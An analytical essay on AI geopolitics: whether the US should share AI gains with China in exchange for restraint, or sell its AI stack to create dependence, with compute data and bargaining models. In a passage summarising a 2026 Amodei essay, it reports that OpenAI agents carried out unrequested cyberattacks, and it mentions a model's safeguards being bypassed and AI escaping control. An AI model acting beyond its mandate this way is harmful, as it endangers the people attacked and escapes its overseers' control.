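# Sharing AI Benefits with Rival States or Making Them Dependent on the Leader's Technology

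## What the leader can offer, and what it means to depend on it

A government whose country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) can keep the technology at home, or it can offer other states access to its AI models, the chips that run them, or part of the wealth they bring in. Some officials and researchers hope that such an offer could also restrain a rival, which would have less reason to race carelessly if it shared in the gains and something to lose in a quarrel if it relied on the leader's technology. The rival's government may see the offer as a trap. In most of this debate, the United States is the leader and China is the rival, behind in the most capable AI but able to compete.

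Such offers are broadly called benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a longer report from the research organisation GovAI, uses the term for efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. It divides the proposals by what is shared. A state can share resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training. It can also share access to finished systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. Or it can share money, through companies that give away profits above some threshold or a global fund that holds shares in AI firms and pays dividends. The summary also counts government loans for buying the leader's technology, so the line between sharing and selling is blurry.

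A state is dependent when it relies on a foreign supplier that would be costly and slow to replace. Buying from abroad does not make it dependent if other suppliers are ready to step in. Dependence can give the supplier leverage, the power to extract concessions by threatening to cut off or degrade access. The strongest leverage comes from a chokepoint, a technology or network position that few control and others cannot quickly replace.

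### Who controls the stack

AI depends on a chain of inputs and services known as the AI stack. In American policy debate, the term usually means chips, cloud computing and models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, uses a wider definition with eight layers: raw materials and the magnets and batteries made from them, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, communications networks, connected devices, and applications.

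The United States is strongest in the middle of that list. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, finds that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. China is strong at the two ends. Rhodium Group describes a Chinese "chokehold" on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and a strong position in wireless equipment and device assembly. Chinese firms also offer cheap AI models that come close to the best American ones.

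So each side can hurt the other, but Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack, whereas the American position depends on allies in Asia and Europe.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to which government can control it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separate where firms have their headquarters from where they produce. Swiss-headquartered firms hold nine positions in the chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, while its own firms hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control.

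### How much computing power each side has

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the most commonly measured part of the AI stack. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites the same data and adds 5% for the European Union. It also reproduces a later count from Epoch AI's cluster data, for October 2025, of 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. This unit expresses all chips as multiples of one Nvidia model, the H100.

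These figures come from a sample. The three groups total about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, while Stanford HAI estimates 17.1 million worldwide, though the comparison is loose because the two counts use different methods. The Chinese figures are probably the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information is public.

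Compute shares by location also don't show who uses the machines. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" 75% of compute, but Epoch AI's shares record where the machines are, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many of them serve remote customers. Those customers include Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 24% of China's compute would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in South-east Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The institute says this supply is hard to measure. Counting compute by location therefore understates what Chinese developers can use, and it omits the compute that foreigners can most easily cut off.

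### Five offers, from the tightest grip to the loosest

The leader can share AI in several ways, which leave it with very different amounts of control. With API access, customers send requests to a model over the internet and the owner keeps the model. With rented cloud compute, customers run their own software on someone else's machines. The leader can also transfer chips outright. A developer can publish a model's "weights", the trained parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Finally, the leader can keep all the technology and share only the benefits it produces.

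| What the leader shares | Who can switch it off | Who can see the use | What survives a break in relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The model's owner, at once | The owner, request by request | Past answers and whatever users built from them |
| Rented compute | The data-centre operator | The operator, in part | Models that the tenant has already trained and copied out |
| Chips sold outright | Nobody, as a rule; the seller can stop new supplies | The buyer | The chips, for their working life |
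| Open weights | Nobody | Whoever runs the model | The model, for good, though it ages |
| Medicines or money | Nobody, after delivery | Little to see | Everything delivered, but no ability to make more |

API access is the easiest to withdraw, and customers can lose it even when nobody means to punish them. In 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a powerful model with heavy safeguards. Days later somebody found a way round the safeguards, and Rhodium Group describes an "abrupt export control shutdown affecting all users". Customers do keep the outputs they have already obtained, and any smaller model they trained on them (a practice called distillation).

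With rented compute, the company able to cut off access may have no loyalty to the leader. It can be a Malaysian firm, or a Chinese one with a data centre in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress notes that such providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses, so the operator may know much that Washington does not. Until recently, American law barely covered this trade. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls (rules that require a government licence to supply certain technology abroad), had advised that they did not apply to renting out computing capacity, since nothing is transferred to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that a rule of November 2026 departs from that advice.

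The same rule also covers chips already exported from the United States. A data centre anywhere that starts to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms now needs an American licence, even for machines it installed earlier, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In principle, this lets the United States cut off that supply, but only if the owner complies or someone detects the violation, and the record on detection is mixed. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs figures for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, though trade statistics alone cannot prove it.

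Once a model's weights are public, the giver has little leverage left beyond the licence terms and the choice of whether to release the next model. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, the model family of the American company Meta, forbids most military uses, though a hostile ministry might ignore it. Abecassis and colleagues also expect national security agencies to press for an end to open releases as models grow more dangerous. A recipient also needs chips to run the model, so open weights end its dependence at only one layer of the stack.

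The finished benefits of AI, such as vaccines or money, seem the safest thing to give. A vaccine that AI helped to design keeps working if diplomatic relations end, and it teaches the recipient almost nothing about building AI. For the same reason, it does little for a government that wants its own AI. Clare and colleagues note that money in particular may not address concerns about self-determination.

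The offers in this list that a rival could trust to last are mostly ones the leader cannot take back, but a leader who hopes to use access as a bargaining tool will prefer offers it can withdraw. Lasting offers also carry dangers. Clare and colleagues warn that sharing development resources could spread dangerous capabilities, intensify competition, and slow progress at the frontier.

### Why a lagging state might worry, and why the leader might care

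A state that falls behind in steel or cars can usually hope to catch up. AI may be different if the leader's systems help to build their successors, because the gap could then widen by itself. Rhodium Group reports that leading laboratories already use their own models to speed up work on the next ones, and that many in Washington believed that the United States could "lock in" its advantage over China. (Rhodium Group thinks this belief foolish. A Chinese planner might still take it seriously.)

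Abecassis and colleagues describe the resulting choice as one between dependency and weakness. Adopting foreign systems makes a state vulnerable to their owners, but a state that holds back may fall behind others in productivity, science and war, perhaps so far that AI-driven cyberattacks make its conventional defences useless. They wrote this about middle-sized economies, and they class China with the United States as able to build frontier AI alone. Their argument applies to China only to the extent that its leaders expect to stay behind, which they may not.

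The leader has a selfish reason to calm this fear. A government that believes it is about to lose for good may cut corners on safety to keep up, or do something worse. Clare and colleagues list reducing the perceived harm of "losing" an AI race as a motive for sharing, alongside making access conditional on common safety standards.

### Three suspicions

Countries that depend on a supplier's technology may suspect that the supplier will make demands later. For example, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the American government warns third countries that if they tolerate evasion, they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in its export control system. A country with many data centres that run on American chips has to take this warning seriously.

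Depending on a supplier creates a risk of surveillance. If a trade ministry uses a foreign model over an API to draft its negotiating positions, the drafts pass through the supplier's computers, and the supplier's government may find a way to read them. Abecassis and colleagues list the copying of sensitive data among the harms of dependency. They think public services are especially exposed because citizens cannot opt out of a service like the tax office, whereas a private firm can change suppliers.

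A country can fall into a dependency trap without being threatened or spied on. Cheap foreign supply takes customers from home producers, skills fade, and by the time the terms worsen the country can no longer make the technology itself. The United States has experienced this with semiconductors. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of bringing production back at more than $500 billion over 20 years, with subsidies still running. Recipients fear roughly this kind of dependence, but Clare and colleagues observe that a leading state may regard it as a positive feature of benefit-sharing.

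### Rivals, allies and everyone else

Most actual offers go to countries that are not rivals. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced a November 2026 deal that lets Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. The United States makes such offers to allies and undecided countries to sell more and to keep Chinese suppliers out. With China, the question is whether access would persuade Beijing to show restraint, or at least keep Chinese firms as customers. Qatar has no prospect of making its own advanced chips, so its eagerness to buy American ones is little evidence of how Beijing will respond to an offer. Third countries' experience does show what it is like to depend on a supplier that changes its terms. After the November rule, analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre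 curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* expected investment in the region's data centres to slow, with Malaysia losing most.

The United States both promotes and restricts exports of AI technology. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later widened the controls, though it has also allowed some sales. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up what became the American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program ("SI" for super intelligence). One of the program's aims, according to the International Trade Administration, is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". In one week of November 2026 the government advanced both policies. The Commerce Department named the first 33 industry groups that will sell complete packages abroad, and ITHome's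 *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, notes that they get priority in export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access, which also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report to the government. As a result, American firms will probably own more of the compute in those five countries, and they will be able to cut off the customers who rent it.

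There are four positions on what the leader and the lagging state should do. Those who favour sharing want the leader to promise its rival a real share of AI's gains in return for restraint. Those who favour selling want American technology in as many countries as possible, and some would include China, so that customers come to rely on it. Those who favour withholding argue that the lead consists of compute and the strongest models, so the leader should keep them from its rival for as long as it can. Those who favour refusal want the lagging state to turn down or limit what the leader offers and build its own "independent and controllable" supply.

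## The case for sharing AI's gains in return for restraint

Advocates of sharing argue that the lagging state fears losing the AI race permanently. That fear may lead it to cut corners on safety, or even to attack the leader's data centres, and the leader speeds up in response. If the leader could promise its rival a real share of the wealth, medicine and security that advanced AI brings, the rival would find second place easier to accept, and both governments could take more time to test their AI systems.

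An AI system that escapes its makers' control could do damage in every country, and so could a pathogen designed with AI's help. Even a self-interested leader might therefore give up part of a very large gain to make such disasters less likely. The political scientist Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory offers a related reason for hope, since it holds that dependence favours peace when future trade looks secure.

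The rival would have to believe the leader's promise to share, though. A promise is credible if the leader will still have a reason to keep it later, or if somebody can force it to. Credibility is the hardest problem for advocates of sharing, and it affects what a leader should offer.

### What the leader could give

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) shows that people who call for benefit-sharing want different things from it. Some want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Governments that lead in AI may also share for foreign policy reasons, such as winning support for safety standards, drawing partners away from a competitor or striking bargains with rivals.

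These aims can conflict. A leader might require recipients to use only its companies' cloud services, which would suit its foreign policy but defeat the recipients' hope of independence. Dennis and colleagues find a precedent in the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty. Many of its technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, and recipients struggled to adapt the green technology to local conditions.

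The leader could share resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money, and each has its own difficulty. Compute is the most flexible resource because a recipient can use it to train models or to run them. Dennis and colleagues point out that resources depend on one another, so chips do little for a country without engineers. That limit gives the United States some reassurance when it shares chips with a poor country, but almost none when it shares them with China, which has the engineers and is short of advanced chips.

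Access to models spares the recipient the cost of developing them. China currently lacks even ordinary commercial access to the best-known American models. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all left China off the lists of countries where they offered their websites and APIs, so opening that access would be a concession in itself. A leader worried about misuse could offer models a generation or more behind its best, or narrow models for uses such as medicine. It could also limit how fast the models run and monitor what customers do with them.

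Money is the most flexible gift and adds least to the rival's ability to build AI, although a large enough sum could buy chips. Under one plan, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies may find this promise easy to make while such profits are hypothetical, but it could be harder to keep. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that the company planned to drop this model to attract investors.

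Governments also have a poor record of sharing wealth. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded that. Dennis and colleagues conclude that recipients would probably be sceptical of promises from leading AI states or companies. If the benefits were suddenly withdrawn, a recipient that had planned around them could be worse off than if it had never joined.

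A leader could also offer security benefits, such as defensive cyber tools, systems that detect new pathogens, or a promise not to build certain offensive weapons. The United States already shares tracking data on objects in space with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. This shows that rivals can share sensitive information when both would suffer from an accident. But collision warnings barely change the balance of power, so they are weak evidence that the same governments could share something that does.

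Some advocates separate benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Giving a rival vaccines or cash leaves the leader about as far ahead as before. Giving it unmonitored use of the leader's strongest model, or a veto over how the leader trains the next one, would make the rival much stronger. If the United States wants China to stop its most advanced AI work, it may have to share some power, because benefits alone would leave China relying on American goodwill.

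### What the proposals ask for

The nearest historical model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposes something similar for AI. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous systems from spreading to non-members. Members would receive some of AI's benefits, partly to compensate for the burden of regulation.

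The nuclear precedent is mixed. Atoms for Peace may have helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. O'Keefe's plan is also easier to apply to countries that want to join an American coalition than to a competitor that could lead one of its own. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles and promises AI infrastructure to poorer countries.

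In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain and deny its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to a widening group of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Because adversaries would receive a share only after they had lost, a Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as terms of surrender.

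By 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI systems have begun to help build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He proposes independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He also wants to keep the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, along with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

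Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as cooperation with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but the steps he lists don't include chips, model access or a share of the revenue. His summary keeps the part of the entente that denies China chips but omits the offer to share.

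The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose r1 model matched recent American ones, made collaboration the rational response for the United States. In October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), they also argued that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

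| Proposal | What the leader gives | Who receives it | What the leader wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe) | A share of AI's benefits | States that join the coalition | Safety rules at home and no spread of dangerous systems |
| The "entente" (Amodei, 2024) | AI's benefits, after gaining a clear lead | Supporters first, adversaries last | Support for the coalition, and an end to competition |
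| Pacing the frontier (Amodei, 2026) | Cooperation on safety, with chip controls kept | China, among other states | Slower development that outsiders can verify |
| Trading throttling for pacing (Goldstein and Salib) | A mutual deal that doesn't fix China in second place | China | Restraint on both sides |

Researchers who care most about poorer countries object that much of this discussion treats those countries as prizes. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may reproduce dependency and that the United States and China may use it as soft power, like foreign aid. They note that countries that provide genetic samples for medical research often don't receive the resulting products, despite international agreements. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine redistribution and technology transfer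 with limits on dangerous capabilities. Wiaterek and Snoeij also ask which countries could bargain for better terms, and suggest India because of its huge market. China has far more bargaining power because it can build advanced AI itself, so a leader would have to offer it more.

### When a rival would accept

A simple calculation shows how much more. Suppose the rival values victory in the AI race at V. It has a chance p of winning if it races, and racing costs it c, so racing is worth pV − c. If it accepts the leader's offer instead, it receives a share s of V, provided that the leader keeps its promise. The rival puts the chance of that at q, so accepting is worth qsV. It will accept if

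q > (pV − c) / (sV).

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let V be 100, p be 0.3 and c be 10. Racing is worth 30 − 10 = 20. An offer of 40% of the gains would be worth 40 to a rival that trusted it completely, so the rival accepts only if q exceeds 0.5. A smaller share demands more trust:

| Share offered | Worth to the rival if the leader keeps its promise | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
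| 50% | 50 | Above 0.40 |
| 40% | 40 | Above 0.50 |
| 30% | 30 | Above 0.67 |
| 25% | 25 | Above 0.80 |
| 20% | 20 | Even certainty only makes it equal to racing |
| 10% | 10 | No amount is enough |

If the leader has the other 70% chance of winning and also pays 10 to race, racing is worth 60 to it, so it would give away at most 40%. The rival wants at least 20%. Any share between the two would leave both better off than a race, because together they would save the 20 they would have spent on racing. But if the rival puts q below 0.5, it needs more than 40%, which the leader won't offer, so the deal fails even if the leader means to keep its word.

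Shared fear of an accident makes agreement easier. Suppose both governments believe that a race carries a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the gains, and that a deal would remove it. Racing is then worth 17 to the rival and 53 to the leader, so the leader could offer up to 47%, and the rival would accept that if q were above about 0.36. Evidence that AI is dangerous strengthens the case for sharing if both governments believe it. A warning from the leader's own companies may not persuade the rival.

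Whether the rival would accept depends heavily on p, its chance of winning, which nobody knows. At p = 0.5, racing is worth 40 to the rival, and an offer of 40% can at best match that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. A government that believes it is half a year behind may put its chance of winning well above 0.3.

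A state that expects the leader to offer it a share of the gains in return for restraint also has a reason to speed up first, because a stronger competitor can demand a larger share. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the smallest share worth accepting from 20% to 30%.

The formula also assumes that the loser of a race gets nothing, which is probably false. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, fell from around 70% to nearly 30% in a year as cheap Chinese models took over. These figures measure usage, not revenue, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. But if second place is worth even 10, racing is worth 27, and the 40% offer beats racing only if q is more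 than about two-thirds.

The trust the rival needs also depends on what happens if the leader breaks its promise. If the rival dismantles its AI programme and the leader then exploits its weakness, the rival ends up worse off than with nothing. If that loss is 20, the trust needed for a 40% share rises from one-half to two-thirds. If the deal lets the rival halt its programme without dismantling it, the rival can restart after a betrayal. If restarting is worth 10, half as much as racing now, the trust needed falls to one-third.

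This is a strong argument for agreements in small steps that either side can reverse. The leader could also pay early, or place money with a neutral party that would hand it over if the leader broke the deal. These arrangements may eventually stop working, because a state whose AI gives it overwhelming military superiority could break any promise without fear of punishment. The rival's trust may therefore collapse just as the gains become largest. Shares the rival already holds in AI companies offer only partial protection, because the leader's government could freeze them.

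A threat lowers the value of racing. If throttling cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.2, racing would be worth 10, and a 40% offer would need a q of only 0.25. This helps explain why Goldstein and Salib want a threat as well as an offer. However, a government that tries to slow its rival may look less likely to share with it later. If the threat reduced q from 0.4 to 0.2, the offer would be worth 8 and the rival would still race.

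The calculation leaves out the risk that the rival takes the money and keeps training models in secret. The leader would want inspections or other evidence of compliance before it paid. Amodei stresses the need for verification, and the embedded evaluators he proposes would let outsiders see inside a company. Persuading China to admit them to its laboratories would be much harder.

### Models of a race with rewards and penalties

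Researchers have built fuller models of the same problem, usually to study how much safety competitors will sacrifice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses how careful to be. Taking less care makes a team more likely to finish first, but also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster. The model uses "enmity" to measure how much a team minds losing. A team with no enmity values another team's safe victory as highly as its own, while a team with full enmity considers it no better than a disaster. Lower enmity makes teams more careful.

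Benefit-sharing could be a practical way to reduce enmity. In this model, sharing can help even if nobody leaves the race, because a competitor that expects a good share of someone else's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. The accept-or-race calculation excludes this possibility because it allows only two choices. The advantage may be fragile, though, because Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, and a sharing agreement with inspections would give them that knowledge.

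The form of the reward matters as well. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) suggesting that some sharing can intensify a race. Technology that narrows the gap gives the lagging state a better chance of winning, which may lead it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the illustration above, suppose the leader delivers chips in advance and they raise the rival's p from 0.3 to 0.4. Racing is then worth 30 to the rival, and the trust needed for a 40% share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Medicine and modest payments improve the rival's chances much less, so a cautious leader should prefer them.

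Penalties and rewards have different side effects. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), The Anh Han and colleagues model developers who can either take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. Punishing reckless developers can slow them down, but it can also suppress worthwhile innovation. Rewarding careful developers can speed up development while keeping it safe, without over-regulation.

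These models do not establish what the United States should offer China, because the researchers chose the payoffs and rules and had no real AI race between states to test them against. Han and colleagues' reward also depends on a developer's conduct, and it is much easier to tell whether a company has run a safety test than whether a foreign government has a secret laboratory.

### Is a deal with China necessary?

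This approach assumes that the United States can get restraint only by offering something in return. A ChinaTalk piece disputes this, concluding that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. If Chinese developers learn a lot from new American models, delaying those models by six months deprives them of about six months of material, and the gap may barely change. Limiting the compute that American laboratories use would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If this argument is right, Washington could regulate its own companies without an agreement.

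If this argument is right, it weakens one reason for sharing, because the leader can be more careful without sharing its gains. But a slowdown by American companies doesn't make Chinese companies test their models, and it doesn't reassure a government that fears permanent inferiority. The argument also relies on China currently depending on American progress. If Chinese developers get better at making their own advances, the same delay would hurt the United States more.

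Beijing may not want to accept restraint in return for a share of AI's gains. The Brussels Times article argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would hold it back just as its advantages began to matter. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the goal of containing China and preserving American dominance.

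Global Times is not neutral, but its suspicion has some basis because Amodei's essay did pair a slowdown with tighter controls on China. A proposal that also gave China something it wanted would be harder to dismiss in this way. Advocates of sharing can therefore take some comfort from the hostile reception, because the essay offered China no share of the gains.

### What Trump and Xi discussed in 2026

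Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up repeatedly. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that it was on the agenda in Beijing in May. The columnist had recently reminded a counterpart in Beijing how slowly Washington and Moscow learned to cooperate on nuclear arms after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets. One remark is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it shows why American advocates should be careful with Cold War precedents, since a lagging power may remember arms agreements as a stage in its rival's victory.

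By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's Washington meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that the meeting produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a promise to meet again. Xi spoke of shared responsibility and of keeping AI under human control, but neither leader agreed to slow it down. Trump posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is".

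An incident line is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because each gains from learning quickly that an apparent attack was an accident. It requires very little restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* draws a comparison with nuclear diplomacy, in which Washington and Moscow signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban crisis, after earlier talks had achieved nothing. Chinese leaders have had no such scare. In 2024 the United States and China did agree that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but the article considers China far less likely to accept limits on its development of AI.

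Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that both leaders spoke warmly despite new friction over American chip restrictions. She writes that their meetings in Beijing and Washington had produced new bodies to manage trade and investment, a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts, better communication on AI risks, and a trade truce until 10 January 2027.

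None of these published results includes an offer to give China access to American AI, or a share of its gains, in return for restraint. The two governments have publicly agreed to talk about AI accidents and have negotiated over tariffs and farm goods. Either side may have privately raised the bargain that advocates of sharing propose, but there is no public sign that anyone offered it to Beijing. China's failure to slow down in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that it would reject such a bargain.

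George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start there to build trust, much as advocates of step-by-step agreements propose. Keeping a promise on soybeans would improve Washington's general reputation with Beijing. But the United States would lose far less by breaking that promise than by handing over 40% of the gains from advanced AI, so keeping it would show little about whether Washington would share those gains.

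## The case for selling the American stack so that others depend on it

Advocates of selling think the United States can gain influence over other countries without first winning their trust. If companies and governments abroad build on American chips, software and models, they will keep buying them because switching is expensive. Those sales fund American firms' next products and give the firms the most say over technical standards. They also deprive Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main rival AI chips, of customers whose purchases would have funded its next generation of chips.

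American officials have been open about wanting others to depend on American technology. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip with reduced computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to the American AI stack, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. CyberScoop reports that Executive Order 14320 presents AI exports as part of an effort to "secure our continued technological dominance". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, writes in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, "The country with the largest ecosystem will win."

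Nvidia had been making a similar case, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House four days before the company announced that H20 sales would resume. Nvidia profits if the government believes this argument, so its support is weak evidence that the argument is true.

The advocates disagree about whether to sell to China. Lutnick and Nvidia want Chinese developers among the customers. The America First Policy Institute wants American AI to become the default everywhere else, but insists that exports not help Chinese companies. It suggests that the government could require technology that verifies where exported chips are. Supporting sales to Brazil is therefore consistent with opposing sales to China.

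### How customers become locked in

Suppose a company trains its models on Nvidia chips. Its programmers probably use PyTorch, a free machine learning library that runs on the chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own software. Where speed matters, they write some code directly for CUDA. After a few years, the company has a lot of software tuned to Nvidia's chips and a staff who know Nvidia's tools. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN, but Rhodium Group considers CUDA far easier to deploy and maintain.

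To switch, the company would have to rewrite the specialised code, check that its models still behave the same way, retrain its engineers, and perhaps run two systems side by side for months, none of which would improve its products.

A widely used system is harder to leave because its developers find bugs, write libraries and answer one another's questions, which makes it easier to use. The America First Policy Institute points out that free software can add to this effect. LangChain, a popular free tool for building AI agents, uses OpenAI's API by default, so a developer who never chose OpenAI may end up paying it.

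Scale matters because designing an advanced chip costs roughly the same no matter how many the company sells. According to the institute, the United States accounted for 19.2% of world semiconductor demand in 2024, but American companies held 50.4% of the market and made about three-quarters of their sales abroad. These figures cover all semiconductors, and AI chips may differ, but they show why an American chip designer would struggle to fund its research from domestic customers alone.

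Lock-in varies across the stack, though. PyTorch also runs on other manufacturers' chips, so a company that avoids writing directly for CUDA can leave more easily. Models are even easier to replace, since a program built to use one can often switch to another with small changes. That may be why American models lost so much of their share of OpenRouter's traffic within a year. Defaults may keep ordinary users better than switching costs do. In 2025 Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. The institute concludes that over 40% of African smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default, although people don't always use the assistant that comes with their phone.

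The institute's historical example is the contest between Europe's GSM and America's CDMA mobile phone standards. CDMA was arguably the better technology, but GSM had won over 90% of the market by 2014 because more companies had adopted it. This supports the claim that adoption can beat quality. It is less useful as a model for keeping the profits with one country's firms, because many manufacturers could build GSM equipment, and Huawei grew partly by selling it.

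### When a locked-in customer leaves

A rough calculation shows how much lock-in can achieve. Let S be the one-off cost of switching from Nvidia to Huawei, a the yearly value of Nvidia's better performance, and T the number of years the company plans ahead. Suppose there is a yearly chance r that Washington cuts the company off, and that a sudden cut-off would cost it L. The company will stay with Nvidia roughly as long as

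S/T + a > rL.

With invented numbers, let S be 50, a be 10, T be 5 and L be 200. Staying is worth 10 + 10 = 20 a year, so the company will tolerate a yearly risk of up to 10%. Huawei can lower that figure in two ways:

| Situation | S | a | Highest yearly risk the customer tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia well ahead | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| Translation software halves the cost of switching | 25 | 10 | 7.5% |
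| Huawei matches Nvidia's performance | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Both | 25 | 0 | 2.5% |

Beijing would probably set L higher relative to the other numbers, because a cut-off that hit every Chinese developer at once would do military and political damage that no single company takes into account. If L is 1,000, the tolerable risk falls to 2% even with Nvidia well ahead. A Chinese company and its government can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chips.

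### The American AI Exports Program

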